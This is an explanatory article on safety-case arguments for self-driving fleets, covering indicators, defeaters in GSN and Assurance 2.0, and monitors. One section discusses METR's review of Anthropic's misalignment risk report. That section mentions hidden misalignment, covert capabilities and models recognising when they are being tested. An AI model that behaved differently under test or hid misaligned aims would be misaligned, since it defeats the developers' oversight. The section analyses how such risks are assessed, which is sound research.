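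Recalibrating a threshold is reasonable when the original was a guess, but it is also an easy way to hide a violation. If the operator of the city fleet raised its threshold from two misses to five, October's reading would become acceptable, but the cars would be no safer. An operator that did this repeatedly would fall into the same practical drift as in the case of the self-taxiing aircraft, where each small relaxation looked harmless. A looser threshold therefore needs an argument at least as good as the argument for the original.

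### Recovering an argument from a standard

Ratiu and colleagues built their tree from UL 4600 and published explanations of it. The standard's core chapters list what a safety case should contain, in numbered clauses with more detailed prompts that range from mandatory to recommended. The provisions on indicators are scattered over five chapters, often without reasons, so Ratiu and colleagues gathered them and worked out which claim each one would support.

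Numbers in the diagrams link goals to the standard, for example Goal 1.1 to section 16.2. The table pairs other provisions with the goals on the same subject.

| UL 4600 | What it covers | Goal on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1.1 | Building indicators into the safety case | 1 |
| 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Defining the indicators | 1.1 |
| 14.6.2.2 | Considering whether a software update requires new indicators | 1.1.2.1 |
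| 9.1.4.6.3 | Linking indicator data to the configuration it came from | 1.1.2.2 |
| 16.3.1 | Collecting violations and metric data | 1.2 |
| 16.3.3 | Using other data to improve the indicators' predictions | 1.2.2.5 |
| 16.3.2 | Improving the product with indicator data | 1.3.3 |

Tracing helps a reviewer separate what the standard requires from what Ratiu and colleagues added, but it does not explain why meeting the requirements would keep the safety case valid. The strategy under Goal 1 is to define indicators and to collect, analyse and respond to violations systematically, as UL 4600 mandates. The standard is therefore an authority for the three goals, but there is little justification for inferring Goal 1 from them.

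NASA researchers had met the same difficulty in aviation. DO-178C, the main standard for software on commercial aircraft, gives almost no reasons for its objectives. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, which has no objectives. *Making the Implicit Explicit* (Holloway, 2013) describes an attempt to recover the assurance case behind the standard. An assurance case is a safety case generalised to other properties, such as correctness. The standard's predecessor had a good record at the time, but Holloway argued that it was hard to predict whether it would keep working without knowing why it had worked.

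He first assumed that every objective would become a claim, but soon abandoned the idea. Some objectives concern the finished software, such as the objective that the code comply with its high-level requirements. Others only affect how confident anyone should be. For example, tests that exercise every statement in a program justify more confidence that it is correct, though they do not make it correct. The rest set the context, such as the objective to define the activities of the software's life cycle. Of the 71 objectives for Level A, he provisionally put 21 in the main argument, 36 in a separate argument about confidence and 14 in the context.

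Ratiu and colleagues keep both kinds of claim in one tree. Coverage (Goal 1.1.1) determines whether the indicators can detect a problem, whereas configuration management (Goal 1.1.2.2) mainly affects how far to trust and interpret a reading. Applying Holloway's method would probably move some of the management goals to a confidence argument, and a reviewer could then see more easily which failures leave a hazard unmonitored.

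Holloway also decided against following the standard's own chapters. Researchers at the MITRE Corporation had followed the chapters of the previous edition, and their top claim was only that its considerations "are taken into account". Such an argument can show compliance, but not why compliance makes software safe. The tree of Ratiu and colleagues falls between these two approaches. Its top claim concerns a real outcome, the validity of the safety case, but its division into definition, collection and response closely follows the order of chapter 16.

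Holloway and Graydon published the finished reconstruction in *Explicate '78* (2018). Their rules were to stay faithful to the standard's text, speculate as little as possible, and write down the whole argument before evaluating it. As a result, many of their warrants are trivial. At Level D, for example, the claim that the high-level requirements properly refine the system's requirements rests on compliance, accuracy with consistency, and traceability. Neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why these are enough, so the warrant merely asserts that they are. Level C adds conditions, such as that the requirements be verifiable, and a reader cannot tell from the text why Level D can do without them.

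Filling in the reasons afterwards would have been difficult. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all of the standard's objectives were needed, but its members had little agreement about why. Holloway and Graydon thought that guessing at the reasons would almost certainly have derailed their project at its first outside review. Anyone who turns UL 4600 into an argument faces a similar choice between a thin warrant that everyone accepts and a fuller one that some of the people who wrote the standard might reject.

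Writing the argument out was still worthwhile because it exposed an assumption. DO-178C infers that software is safe from the claim that it is correct. Correct software can be dangerous if its requirements are wrong, so this inference holds only if a separate safety process has already supplied every requirement needed for safety. Holloway and Graydon found that some critics of the standard seemed unaware of this assumption.

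Goal 1 similarly depends on the safety case it starts from, since it concerns keeping that case valid. If the engineers overlooked a hazard when they wrote the safety case, there may be no claim about it and therefore no indicator. Goal 1.3.1.3 would add a lagging indicator once the hazard was discovered, possibly through an accident. The Nimrod safety case, which missed the key dangers, would have been a poor basis for any set of indicators.

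### What the structure leaves out

Several goals use words such as "sufficient" and "timely" without a measure for them, so two engineers could accept the same goal and disagree about whether the fleet meets it. Holloway and Graydon had this problem with "accurate", which DO-178C does not define, and they explicitly assumed that the people involved had agreed on a meaning elsewhere. An operator could do the same for Goal 1.1.1.2 by stating, for example, that a leading indicator must give at least two weeks' warning at the fleet's current mileage.

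The structure also gives no explicit role to good readings. Its goals for analysis and response mostly apply after a violation, so a year without one leads to no particular step. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) makes the same point about qualitative arguments generally, in which sustained good performance counts only indirectly, through periodic reviews or expert assessments. This caution is defensible because a reading without a violation may prove little, but an operator that wants credit for its record needs an additional argument.

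A car also can't always measure the quantity that matters. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its safety engineers want to monitor the probability of a missed detection while it drives, but the vehicle can't measure that directly. The specialists who built the detector may instead propose monitoring the detector's own uncertainty estimates, or external conditions that affect its performance, such as weather, time of day and speed. Each substitute adds a claim that it tracks the probability of a missed detection, and readers can't tell from a general goal of sufficient coverage whether anyone has checked that claim.

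In the German research project where Schubert and colleagues developed their process for choosing indicators, it was often unclear who needed what information about an indicator. They therefore have a coordinator bring together the safety engineers, the system architects and the experts on each function, and document their decisions. Goal 1.1.2 of the indicator argument requires a well-defined process but does not assign these roles.

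Ratiu and colleagues present their structure as a first step towards an argument pattern, a template with placeholders that a company can fill in for its own product. They drew it in a simplified notation, wrote objections to some of its goals and proposed monitors to test them. They did not apply it to a real fleet. They planned to collect comments from the people who would use it, extend its coverage and eventually automate the process with software tools.

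No later version seems to have appeared by late 2026, and no company seems to have said publicly that it uses the structure. One of its four creators, Torben Stolte, co-wrote the 2026 work on automated trucks, which develops a life cycle for safety arguments but does not build on the earlier structure. In that work, Loba and colleagues do add a useful step. If a violation reveals that the template lacked a necessary claim, they would correct the template as well as the argument for that vehicle, so that later projects do not have the same omission.

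A different method has come closer to industrial use. Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer (2025), in *The Sotif Meta-Algorithm*, combine hazard analysis and fault trees with a structured way of generating safety metrics, then test statistically whether the metrics agree between simulation and reality. They revised the method after applying it to commercial deployments of autonomous vehicles. This is evidence that companies derive metrics systematically, but not that they write out an argument for relying on the resulting set. Some may do so privately. Schubert and colleagues assume that companies such as Waymo and Zoox follow defined processes for choosing indicators, but know of none that is public.

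## Defeaters and challenge claims: how an objection is recorded and what it brings down

Ratiu and colleagues included both reasons and objections in their indicator argument. This requires deciding which part of the argument each objection applies to and how much of the rest fails as a result. The GSN standard and Assurance 2.0 have different rules for this, so the same objection can leave a safety case intact under one and incomplete under the other.

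### Attacking the claim or attacking its support

Suppose an operator argues: "There were no violations this quarter, so the detector is safe."

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For example, in a track test the detector missed a child-sized dummy in 4 of 20 runs. If the test was sound, the detector is not safe, whatever is in the log.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the support offered does not establish the claim, whether or not the claim is true. For example, a software fault stopped a third of the cars from sending recordings, so those cars would have shown no violations however many people they missed. The detector may still be excellent, but the quarter's violation count is no longer a good reason to think so. An objection to the evidence itself, such as that somebody edited the log, is also undercutting, because it removes support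 without showing that the claim is false.

The two kinds of objection need different answers. The operator has to answer the track test by improving the detector or showing that the test was flawed. A better detector would not make up for the missing recordings, so the operator has to recover the data or find other evidence.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates undercutting with a vehicle travelling at 80 mph. The speed suggests that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but this doesn't follow if the road is private. The working group also warns against overusing this kind of objection. Safety arguments are inductive, so in theory a critic can always think of a circumstance in which the evidence is right and the conclusion wrong. Trying to answer every such objection would mean seeking a proof that nobody can provide.

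### Accepting Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument

A reviewer can agree with a claim and still undercut the argument for it. A recent case concerns the *Risk Report* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, published in August 2026. One section argues in eight numbered claims that there is little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and Claims 5 and 6 concern how far safeguards would limit the harm.

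METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

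This is an undercutting objection. The reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would have given a different answer if the risk had been higher, but they did not present evidence that the models were misaligned. If they were right, the finding of low risk is weak evidence, much like a log that shows no misses because it cannot record them.

The disagreement matters in practice even though both sides concluded that the risk is low. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, that conclusion could fail with the next, more capable model, but it could hold for longer if the reason is that the models are well aligned and closely monitored. An operator who records only that the reviewer agreed would lose the disagreement about why the risk is low.

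A critic could also undercut the step to Claim 3 from the four claims that support it. Those claims are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each supports only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Claim 3 is that it is "very unlikely". That step is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are largely independent, but much weaker if they share a flaw. Anthropic lists one possible shared flaw among its limitations, which is that models may recognise more often than the company believes that they are in a test.

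METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) more bluntly undercut another argument, in which Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

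### How GSN records a challenge

Before 2021, some GSN diagrams showed objections in a "problem" box, which looked like a goal in a different colour. Version 3 of the GSN standard discourages that box and replaces it with a dialectic extension. The slides in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) connect the change to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

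The extension reuses the existing boxes and adds one arrow and one mark:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dashed line with an open arrowhead | Challenges whatever it points to |
| Rectangle at the start of that line | A counter-goal: a claim that would undermine the target if it were true |
| Circle at the start of that line | A counter-solution: evidence that undermines the target directly |
| Cross over a box or arrow | Defeated |

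A counter-goal is GSN's form of a challenge claim. The challenge is complete only when the author has supported the counter-goal with its own argument and evidence. Until then, the challenge puts its target in doubt.

A challenge can point to any box or arrow, so choosing the right one is important. The working group warns that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the real problem is the conclusion drawn from it. In the case of the missing recordings, the log may accurately record everything the operator received, and a cross over it would wrongly suggest that its contents were false. The objection belongs on the step from the log to the claim about the detector.

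If a goal rests on a single sub-goal, the author can point the challenge at the arrow between them. If it rests on several, the author has to point the challenge at a strategy box between the goal and its sub-goals, adding the box if there isn't one already. Suppose two sub-goals support the claim that a car avoids pedestrians: the car detects them, and it brakes in time. The diagram shows two arrows, but there is only one inference, that detecting and braking are together enough. A critic who thinks the car must also be able to steer around people is objecting to that inference and not to either arrow on its own, so GSN treats the inference as indivisible.

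A challenge can also be challenged. Suppose the counter-goal is that a third of the cars sent no recordings. Someone who disagrees can attack that claim, the evidence for it or any other part of its supporting argument. They can also attack the dashed arrow, which means accepting the claim but denying that it matters, perhaps because those cars were in the workshop all quarter. In the working group's example, a successful counter-challenge puts a cross over the defeated part of the challenge and removes the cross from the original target.

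Readers need to know what process produced a diagram before they interpret its crosses. In the worked example, drawing a challenge immediately defeats its target, which stays defeated unless someone counters the challenge. The working group also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt that the team must resolve. A new objection could therefore produce a cross in one company's diagram but not in another's.

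### How far defeat spreads in GSN

GSN has no fixed rule for what happens to the rest of an argument once part of it is defeated. The working group leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. It expects teams facing a strong challenge to restructure the argument more often than they trace the effects of the defeat through it.

Its examples show how much freedom this gives the experts. In one, a challenge defeats the strategy beneath a goal. The experts decide that the sub-goals are not enough to support the goal but still consider it true, so it is not marked with a cross. The goal now has no support, which the team must fix before finishing the argument.

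In another example, three sub-goals support a claim. The working group suggests thinking of them as an argument about the product, an argument about the process that created it, and evidence from the field. Counter-evidence defeats one of the three. The group concludes that the claim still stands on the other two, but that the claim and everything that depends on it now have weaker support.

An indicator's readings are evidence from the field. Under this approach, an operator could discover that its log was unreliable and still keep the claim that the vehicle is safe, based on the vehicle's design and testing. That judgement may be right, but the people who make it are often the people who wrote the argument, and the dialectic was supposed to protect against their bias.

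### Two meanings of "rebut"

Some terms have conflicting meanings in GSN diagrams and other work on defeaters. In Hawkins's classification, a rebuttal attacks the conclusion, and an undercutting objection attacks the connection between the conclusion and its support.

The GSN standard's worked examples classify an objection by its source instead. A challenge from a goal "rebuts" and a challenge from a solution "undercuts", whatever the target. This can reverse the labels:

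| Objection | Hawkins | GSN worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| A test report shows that the detector misses people (evidence against a claim) | Rebuts | Undercuts |
| "The log lacks a third of the cars" (a claim against the step from log to conclusion) | Undercuts | Rebuts |

The standard is inconsistent, because its chapter on reviewing arguments uses the words much as Hawkins does. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges the clash in two footnotes and promises to resolve it in the next version. Classifying objections by target is more useful, because readers can then tell what sort of answer each one needs. Otherwise, a note that "someone undercut the claim about the detector" could mean either that the detector is bad or that nobody knows whether it is.

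### Three values in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 replaces much of the expert judgement about how the defeat of one claim affects others with fixed rules. Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported when the argument has not settled whether it is true, either because part of the argument is unfinished or because somebody has challenged it.

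The values are assigned from the bottom of the argument up. An assumption counts as true, and a claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported. A claim about what the evidence measures is true if the evidence is present. A claim about what the evidence means is true if the evidence for it is strong, unsupported if that evidence is weak, and false if there is strong counter-evidence. Each claim higher up is true if all its sub-claims are true and so is any side claim, which states a condition for the step, such as that the sub-claims cover every case. Otherwise, it is unsupported.

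A false sub-claim removes a reason to believe the claim above it, but it isn't a reason to believe that claim is false. Suppose the argument is that if the camera detects every pedestrian, the car avoids them. If the camera misses someone, the car may still avoid them, because the lidar could detect them in time. Logicians call the mistake of inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A" denying the antecedent.

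METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) avoids this fallacy. METR thought it plausible that models covered by Anthropic's August report had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If someone had argued that the risk was low because the models were below the threshold, METR's doubt would have removed that reason without showing that the risk was high.

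A defeater records an objection and can point to any part of the argument. It can begin as a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here". A defeater that points to a claim affects that claim, while one that points to a piece of evidence or a reasoning step affects the claim directly above it.

Most defeaters are ordinary ones, which call something into question without being its precise opposite. "The log lacks a third of the cars" is an ordinary defeater of the claim that the detector is safe. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, such as "the detector is not safe". The two kinds have different effects:

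| Value of the defeater | Effect of an ordinary defeater on the claim | Effect of an exact defeater on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unsupported | False |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| False | None | True |

An ordinary defeater can never make a claim false, because a reason for doubt is not a disproof. But it doesn't have to be true to do damage. A doubt that nobody has investigated is unsupported, and this is enough to make the claim unsupported too, along with every claim above it that relies on it. For a claim with an ordinary defeater, the rule amounts to:

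claim is true if (all sub-claims are true) and (any side claim is true) and (the defeater is false)

The burden of proof is therefore on the people who wrote the safety case. A critic only has to raise a doubt, and the top claim cannot count as true again until someone shows that the doubt is false, changes the argument or explicitly accepts the doubt as a residual risk.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that any rule for spreading doubt can be disputed. Their rules send doubt upwards only, although one could argue that a challenge near the top should also cast doubt on the work below it, which may be supporting the wrong claim. When they published the rules in 2024, their software did not yet implement the reasoning about false claims.

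### One challenge and one reply under both schemes

A small invented argument shows where the two approaches differ. It has a goal, a strategy and two sub-goals:

- Goal 1: The detector misses no more than two pedestrians per thousand miles.
- Strategy: Argue from this quarter's log to the detector's general performance.
- Goal 2: The log shows no violation this quarter.
- Goal 3: This quarter's routes and weather were typical.

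An engineer finds that the main server received nothing from the cars at the northern depot. She writes a challenge claim, "the log lacks the northern depot's recordings", and points it at the strategy. A colleague finds that the files arrived through a backup server and that their number matches the count stored in the cars, so he replies with a counter-challenge, "the log contains the northern depot's recordings".

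| Stage | GSN | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | No crosses | Goals 1, 2 and 3 are true |
| The engineer raises the challenge but has not yet supported it | Dashed arrow to the strategy; a cross over the strategy if the team's process requires one | Challenge is unsupported; Goal 1 becomes unsupported |
| The server's records appear to confirm it | Cross over the strategy; experts decide what happens to Goal 1 | Challenge is true; Goal 1 stays unsupported |
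| The colleague proves that the files are in the log | Crosses over the challenge and its arrow; none over the strategy | Challenge is false; Goal 1 is true again |

Goals 2 and 3 keep their standing throughout. Nobody has disputed what the log shows or whether the quarter was typical.

Both schemes reach the same result because the colleague's reply is the exact opposite of the challenge and he can prove it. If he had found only that the main server's records were unreliable that month, he would have a reason to distrust the evidence for the challenge, but he would not have shown that the depot's recordings are in the log. A GSN team that follows the working group's worked example could still count the challenge as defeated and restore the strategy. In Assurance 2.0, the reply would be an ordinary defeater, so the challenge would change only from true to unsupported. Goal 1 would still be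 unsupported, and the colleague would have to look for the files.

The stricter result is better here, since the operator still doesn't know whether it has a complete log. But in the working group's example with three sub-goals, where the experts kept the claim after losing the field evidence, Assurance 2.0 would make the claim unsupported. A team that believed the other two sub-goals were enough would have to rewrite the argument to rest on those two alone, and justify the new step. A doubt that takes a minute to write can also keep a large safety case open until someone investigates it.

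Software cannot reliably detect when one English sentence negates another, so in Assurance 2.0 the author of a case has to mark a defeater as exact. The software then ignores any argument beneath the defeater's target. In the example, it would ignore the main server's records, and a later reader would want a note explaining why they were misleading.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider their own approach the best balance of usefulness and rigour. However, they compare it with GSN on the features of the two notations, not on results from projects that used them.

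### Arguing by elimination

Eliminative argumentation makes objections the main argument, whereas the methods described so far start with reasons for a claim and then add objections. The author states that the system is unsafe, lists every reason why this might be so, and tries to refute each one. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein turned it into a method for assurance.

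The structure of the argument changes with its direction. Bloomfield and colleagues use a newly installed electric light as an example. To show that it works, an electrician needs the bulb, the switch and the wiring all to be in order. To show that it doesn't work, one fault in any of them is enough. The logical form is:

not (bulb OK and switch OK and wiring OK) = bulb faulty or switch faulty or wiring faulty

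An author who argues by elimination therefore has to refute every item on the list. In a more elaborate version of the example, a critic objects that the light may work now but soon fail, because the bulb, the switch or the wiring might wear out. The bulb is a long-lasting LED, which refutes the first possibility. But nobody has examined the switch or the wiring, so the objection remains unsettled and the claim that the light is OK is unsupported. The original author overlooked future failures, so the sensible response is to add a claim about them to the main argument.

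Refuting every listed reason for a counter-claim still doesn't refute the counter-claim if the list is incomplete. Suppose the counter-claim is that a detector is unsafe, and the list gives three possible reasons: it misses people in low sun, people partly hidden by parked cars, and people lying in the road. The developer could refute all three and still have a detector that misses people in wheelchairs. Concluding that the detector is safe would be denying the antecedent again, unless these were the only ways it could be unsafe. The Assurance 2.0 rule for such a list therefore makes the counter-claim true if any reason is true and unsupported otherwise, even if every reason is false. The author has to justify separately that the list is complete.

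A conventional safety case can overlook a hazard in the same way. The advantage of elimination is psychological, in that it guards against confirmation bias. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of elimination being used successfully on real systems, but they prefer positive arguments and would use elimination mainly to counter complacency and refute defeaters.

### Whether objections belong in the finished safety case

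Bloomfield and colleagues regard defeaters as temporary. If an objection is right, the team must correct the argument, and possibly the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a small enough residual risk. An objection found to be wrong has no further effect on the argument. A finished case should contain no unresolved objections, although the team can keep resolved ones as commentary for future developers who may have similar doubts.

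The GSN standard is more permissive. Defeaters may stay in a completed diagram to record doubts the team has accepted or objections it has resolved. The author can also move them to a separate module, hide them in a graphical layer or leave them in an earlier version of the file.

Hawkins sees great value in keeping the history, because seeing the objections gives readers reason to think the authors looked for problems. But he recognizes that a diagram showing every objection would soon overwhelm readers and hide the main argument about risk. His compromise is to keep the objections in a separate view that readers can switch on and off.

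All of these positions allow a team to keep a record of objections, but the record needs to show how each objection ended. In Hawkins's insulin pump example, one challenge is that a user might modify the pump, and the developers answer it with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. Another is evidence that the pump's materials can cause allergic reactions, a hazard missing from the hazard log. The developers answer it by adding the hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument. Hawkins describes both answers as rebutting the challenge, but the first challenge was a false alarm and the second exposed a real omission. A reviewer would learn much more from the second about how thorough the original hazard analysis was.

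In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is "refuted" if it was wrong and "addressed" if it applied until the team changed something. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding a description of the original problem and its solution to an addressed defeater, because the objection may make little sense once the flaw is gone from the argument.

An objection can also be false when a team finishes the safety case and become true later. The log may contain all of the northern depot's recordings this quarter, but a server failure could leave some out next quarter. Hawkins therefore wants teams to record realistic challenges even before evidence for them exists, and to consider monitoring the system in use for that evidence. Ratiu and colleagues took this approach with the eleven challenge claims in their indicator argument.

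## Challenge claims against the indicator argument, and monitors that test them

Ratiu and colleagues aimed their eleven challenge claims at the goals they considered most uncertain. They did not challenge the dependability of data collection, for example, because they thought it less uncertain. To test whether the challenges are true, they proposed eight meta-indicators, monitors that check whether the set of indicators is working.

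### Eleven ways the argument could fail

Challenges 1 to 4 concern the choice of indicators, 5 to 8 the analysis of violations, and 9 to 11 the response. Ratiu and colleagues do not label their challenges as rebutting or undercutting, so the labels in the third column are inferred from their wording. The evidence in the last column is illustrative and assumes a self-driving fleet.

| Challenge | Goal it attacks | Type | Evidence that would support it |
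|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In a complex system and an open, changing world, no set of indicators can sufficiently detect when the safety case stops being valid | 1.1: a sufficient set | Rebutting | A proof that covers every possible set |
| 2. Indicators miss some violations of their claims, possibly unacceptably many | 1.1.1.1: enough lagging indicators | Undercutting | Police records of collisions that no indicator registered |
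| 3. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading indicators predict well enough | 1.1.1.2: early enough warning | Undercutting | A collision that came with too little warning |
| 4. The safety case is too large for indicators to cover every branch sufficiently | 1.1.1.3: coverage of the important parts | Undercutting, or rebutting if the uncovered branch is important | A review that finds an important branch without an indicator |
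| 5. Nobody can guarantee the teams enough time to respond before a loss | 1.2.2.2: timely analysis of leading indicators | Undercutting | A collision while engineers are still analysing the warning |
| 6. Engineers might not find some causes quickly or precisely enough | 1.2.2.3: root causes | Undercutting | A violation still unexplained when the operator has to respond |
| 7. Nobody can guarantee in advance that an analysis of correlations will detect every relevant change | 1.2.2.4: trends and correlations | Undercutting | An ageing sensor that a mechanic finds after the analysis missed it |
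| 8. With too much data, or gaps in it, nobody can guarantee in advance that other data will improve the indicators enough | 1.2.2.5: use of other data | Undercutting | A year of extra data and no better predictions |
| 9. The response might be too late or ineffective | 1.3: adequate response | Undercutting | The same violation again after the response |
| 10. Updated indicators might not check the safety case sufficiently better | 1.3.1.2 and 1.3.1.3: updated indicators | Undercutting | Another collision without warning after the update |
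| 11. Restrictions on driving might not be enough to avoid losses | 1.3.2.1: restricted operation | Undercutting | A collision at the reduced speed |

Challenge 1 is the only one whose wording directly contradicts the goal it challenges. If no set of indicators can be sufficient, the operator's set is not sufficient. Accidents without warning can't prove that no set can be sufficient, because they are evidence only against the set in use, and a different set might have given warning. Refuting the challenge would not help the operator much, because the sufficient set might not be the one in its cars.

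The challenge also depends on what "sufficiently" means. Any set of indicators will almost certainly miss some false claims. It would then be insufficient if it had to catch them all, but could still be sufficient if it only had to keep risk within agreed limits. A narrower challenge, such as "our indicators gave no warning of the collision on 3 May", would be easier to test.

Challenge 4 is almost certainly true of the whole safety case, but the goal it challenges concerns only the important parts. An operator can test the challenge before its cars start driving by listing the branches whose failure could injure someone and checking which have no indicator.

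### Challenges that no fleet could refute

Challenges 3, 5, 7 and 8 are all claims that something is not guaranteed. The lack of a guarantee does not contradict the goals being challenged, which only require the warning, the time or the analysis to be sufficient. For example, a smoke alarm may turn out to be adequate for the year even though nobody could guarantee in January that it would sound in every fire.

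The same objection applies to almost any safety argument. Under Assurance 2.0, a team that recorded challenge 3 as worded would have to either explicitly accept the doubt as a residual risk or treat Goal 1 as unsupported forever, however well its indicators predicted collisions. A team using GSN could decide that the challenge matters little, but then it would have gained little by recording it.

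These challenges make more sense as reasons to monitor. Before launch, nobody knows how well the leading indicators will predict collisions, so the operator has to find out on the road. To be monitored, a challenge must be worded so that the data could show it to be false. Challenge 3, for example, could become "at least one collision last year came with less than two weeks' warning".

Challenge 5 could become "analysing a violation takes longer than the average time between collisions". If analysis takes three weeks, as in the earlier example, the reworded challenge would be true of the fleet of a thousand cars, which would have a collision every ten days on average, but false of the fleet of ten, which would have one about every three years.

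Challenges 2, 6, 9, 10 and 11 are also hard to refute, because they concern what can or might happen. But one event can turn the possibility into a fact. If engineers fail to explain a violation in June, for example, challenge 6 becomes "engineers did not find the cause of the June violation". That contradicts the goal of finding the root cause of every violation, so the challenge is now rebutting.

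### Objections missing from the list

Ratiu and colleagues kept their list short for reasons of space. The five objections that follow are additions to it, not their own.

Another challenge claim is that the threshold is too loose. Suppose that collisions become likely at four misses per thousand miles, but engineers have set the threshold at five. Between those rates, the indicator raises no alarm, so the operator has nothing to analyse. Challenge 2 covers part of this problem, since it concerns claims that are false while the reading is good. But it attributes the problem to a limit that all indicators share, whereas engineers can correct a badly chosen threshold.

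One challenge claim is that most violations are false alarms. Even a car well within its limit can violate its threshold by chance in about 8% of thousand-mile stretches. At that rate, a fleet driving 20,000 miles a day would produce about 1.6 false alarms a day, or 34 during a three-week analysis. The engineers would either fall behind or learn to ignore the alarms, and a real fault could go unnoticed.

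One challenge claim is that staff manage the number rather than the risk. If bonuses depend on missed detections, managers have a reason to count doubtful cases as detections or to send the cars to quieter roads. The reading then improves, and the operator appears to meet all its goals. An independent count that did not improve at the same time would support this challenge.

One challenge claim is "The fix introduces a new fault." New software can remove the cause of one violation and create another, which the existing indicators may not measure. Ratiu and colleagues challenge the response as a whole and the restrictions on driving, but they don't separately challenge the goal of updating the system.

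One challenge claim is "The cars do not report every violation." Ratiu and colleagues may be right that collecting data dependably is easier than predicting accurately, but a collection failure is also harder to notice.

### What the eight meta-indicators detect

Each meta-indicator checks for a pattern that would support one or more of the challenges. Ratiu and colleagues give an explicit action for some meta-indicators and only a diagnosis for others. The table marks the action for the latter as implied.

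| Meta-indicator | Challenges it tests | Pattern it detects | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A loss occurs, but no lower-level indicator shows a violation | Add indicators that warn earlier (implied) |
| 2 | 2, 3 and 4 | A higher-level indicator shows a violation, but no lower-level one does | Define more lower-level indicators |
| 3 | 5 | A low-level indicator shows new violations before engineers finish analysing its earlier ones | Take contingency measures immediately |
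| 4 | 6 | Engineers find no conclusive cause for a violation | Improve the system's diagnostics |
| 5 | 7 and 8 | Low-level violations continue, and neither correlations nor other data explain them | Collect different data or revise the indicators (implied) |
| 6 | 9 | The same indicator shows further violations after a response | Find a better response (implied) |
| 7 | 10 | Higher-level violations still come as a surprise after an update to the lower-level indicators | Expect more surprises in that branch and revise its indicators again (implied) |
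| 8 | 11 | After a restriction on driving, the same indicator or a higher-level one shows further violations | Tighten the restrictions immediately, and ground the fleet if necessary |

Meta-indicator 2 can be useful before anyone is hurt. Suppose the higher-level indicator counts near misses with pedestrians and the lower-level ones count missed detections and slow braking. If near misses exceed their threshold while detection and braking look normal, something else is bringing the cars too close to people. The cars might be predicting pedestrians' paths poorly, in which case the operator needs an indicator for prediction.

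### Where the monitors fall short

Meta-indicator 1 can detect a problem only after a loss, and a few losses provide little evidence. If the lower-level indicators give warning of 80% of losses, there is a 51% chance that warnings will precede all of the first three losses and the monitor will find nothing wrong.

The monitor can also fail to trigger when it should. As worded, it triggers only if no lower-level indicator shows a violation, and a large fleet may always have some violation somewhere. With 200 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a violation in a given week, at least one would show a violation in 87% of weeks. A collision with a cyclist would then seldom trigger the monitor, even if the only lower-level violation was a door sensor fault. The operator would need to count only violations that concern the same hazard and come early enough to act on.

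Meta-indicator 2 depends on a working higher-level indicator. This limits its use for testing challenge 2, which is that the lagging indicators near the top of the safety case may not catch everything they should. If those indicators miss a collision and the lower-level ones also show nothing, the monitor has no mismatch to detect. The operator would have to find the collision in records that do not come from its own indicators.

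The false alarms described above would trigger meta-indicator 3. New violations would arrive every day during a three-week analysis, so the monitor would prompt contingency measures even though the fleet's cars were well within their limit. Meta-indicator 4 can fail to raise an alarm when it should, because a team under pressure can name a plausible cause and close the investigation, leaving no unexplained violation to detect.

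Meta-indicator 8 can make a working restriction look ineffective. If a camera misses people in low sun and the operator limits the cars to 20 mph, the camera will still miss them, but another sensor will have more time to detect them and the car will have more time to stop. As the monitor is worded, the continuing misses would be a reason to tighten restrictions. It makes more sense to apply the monitor to something the lower speed should reduce, such as near misses.

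Most of the monitors also lack the numbers that an indicator needs. Meta-indicator 6, for example, applies when a response does not "sufficiently" prevent further violations. An operator would have to decide how many further violations are too many, and over what distance.

### Monitors for the monitors

The argument for relying on a monitor could also be wrong. The monitor for repeat violations depends on the claims that the cars report violations, engineers file them under the right indicator, and somebody knows which cars have the fix. A critic could write challenge claims against each of these. The operator could then build monitors to test those challenges, but the new monitors would need an argument too. Ratiu and colleagues call the argument for using indicators "just" another argument, which needs continuous validation, and so does the argument for using monitors.

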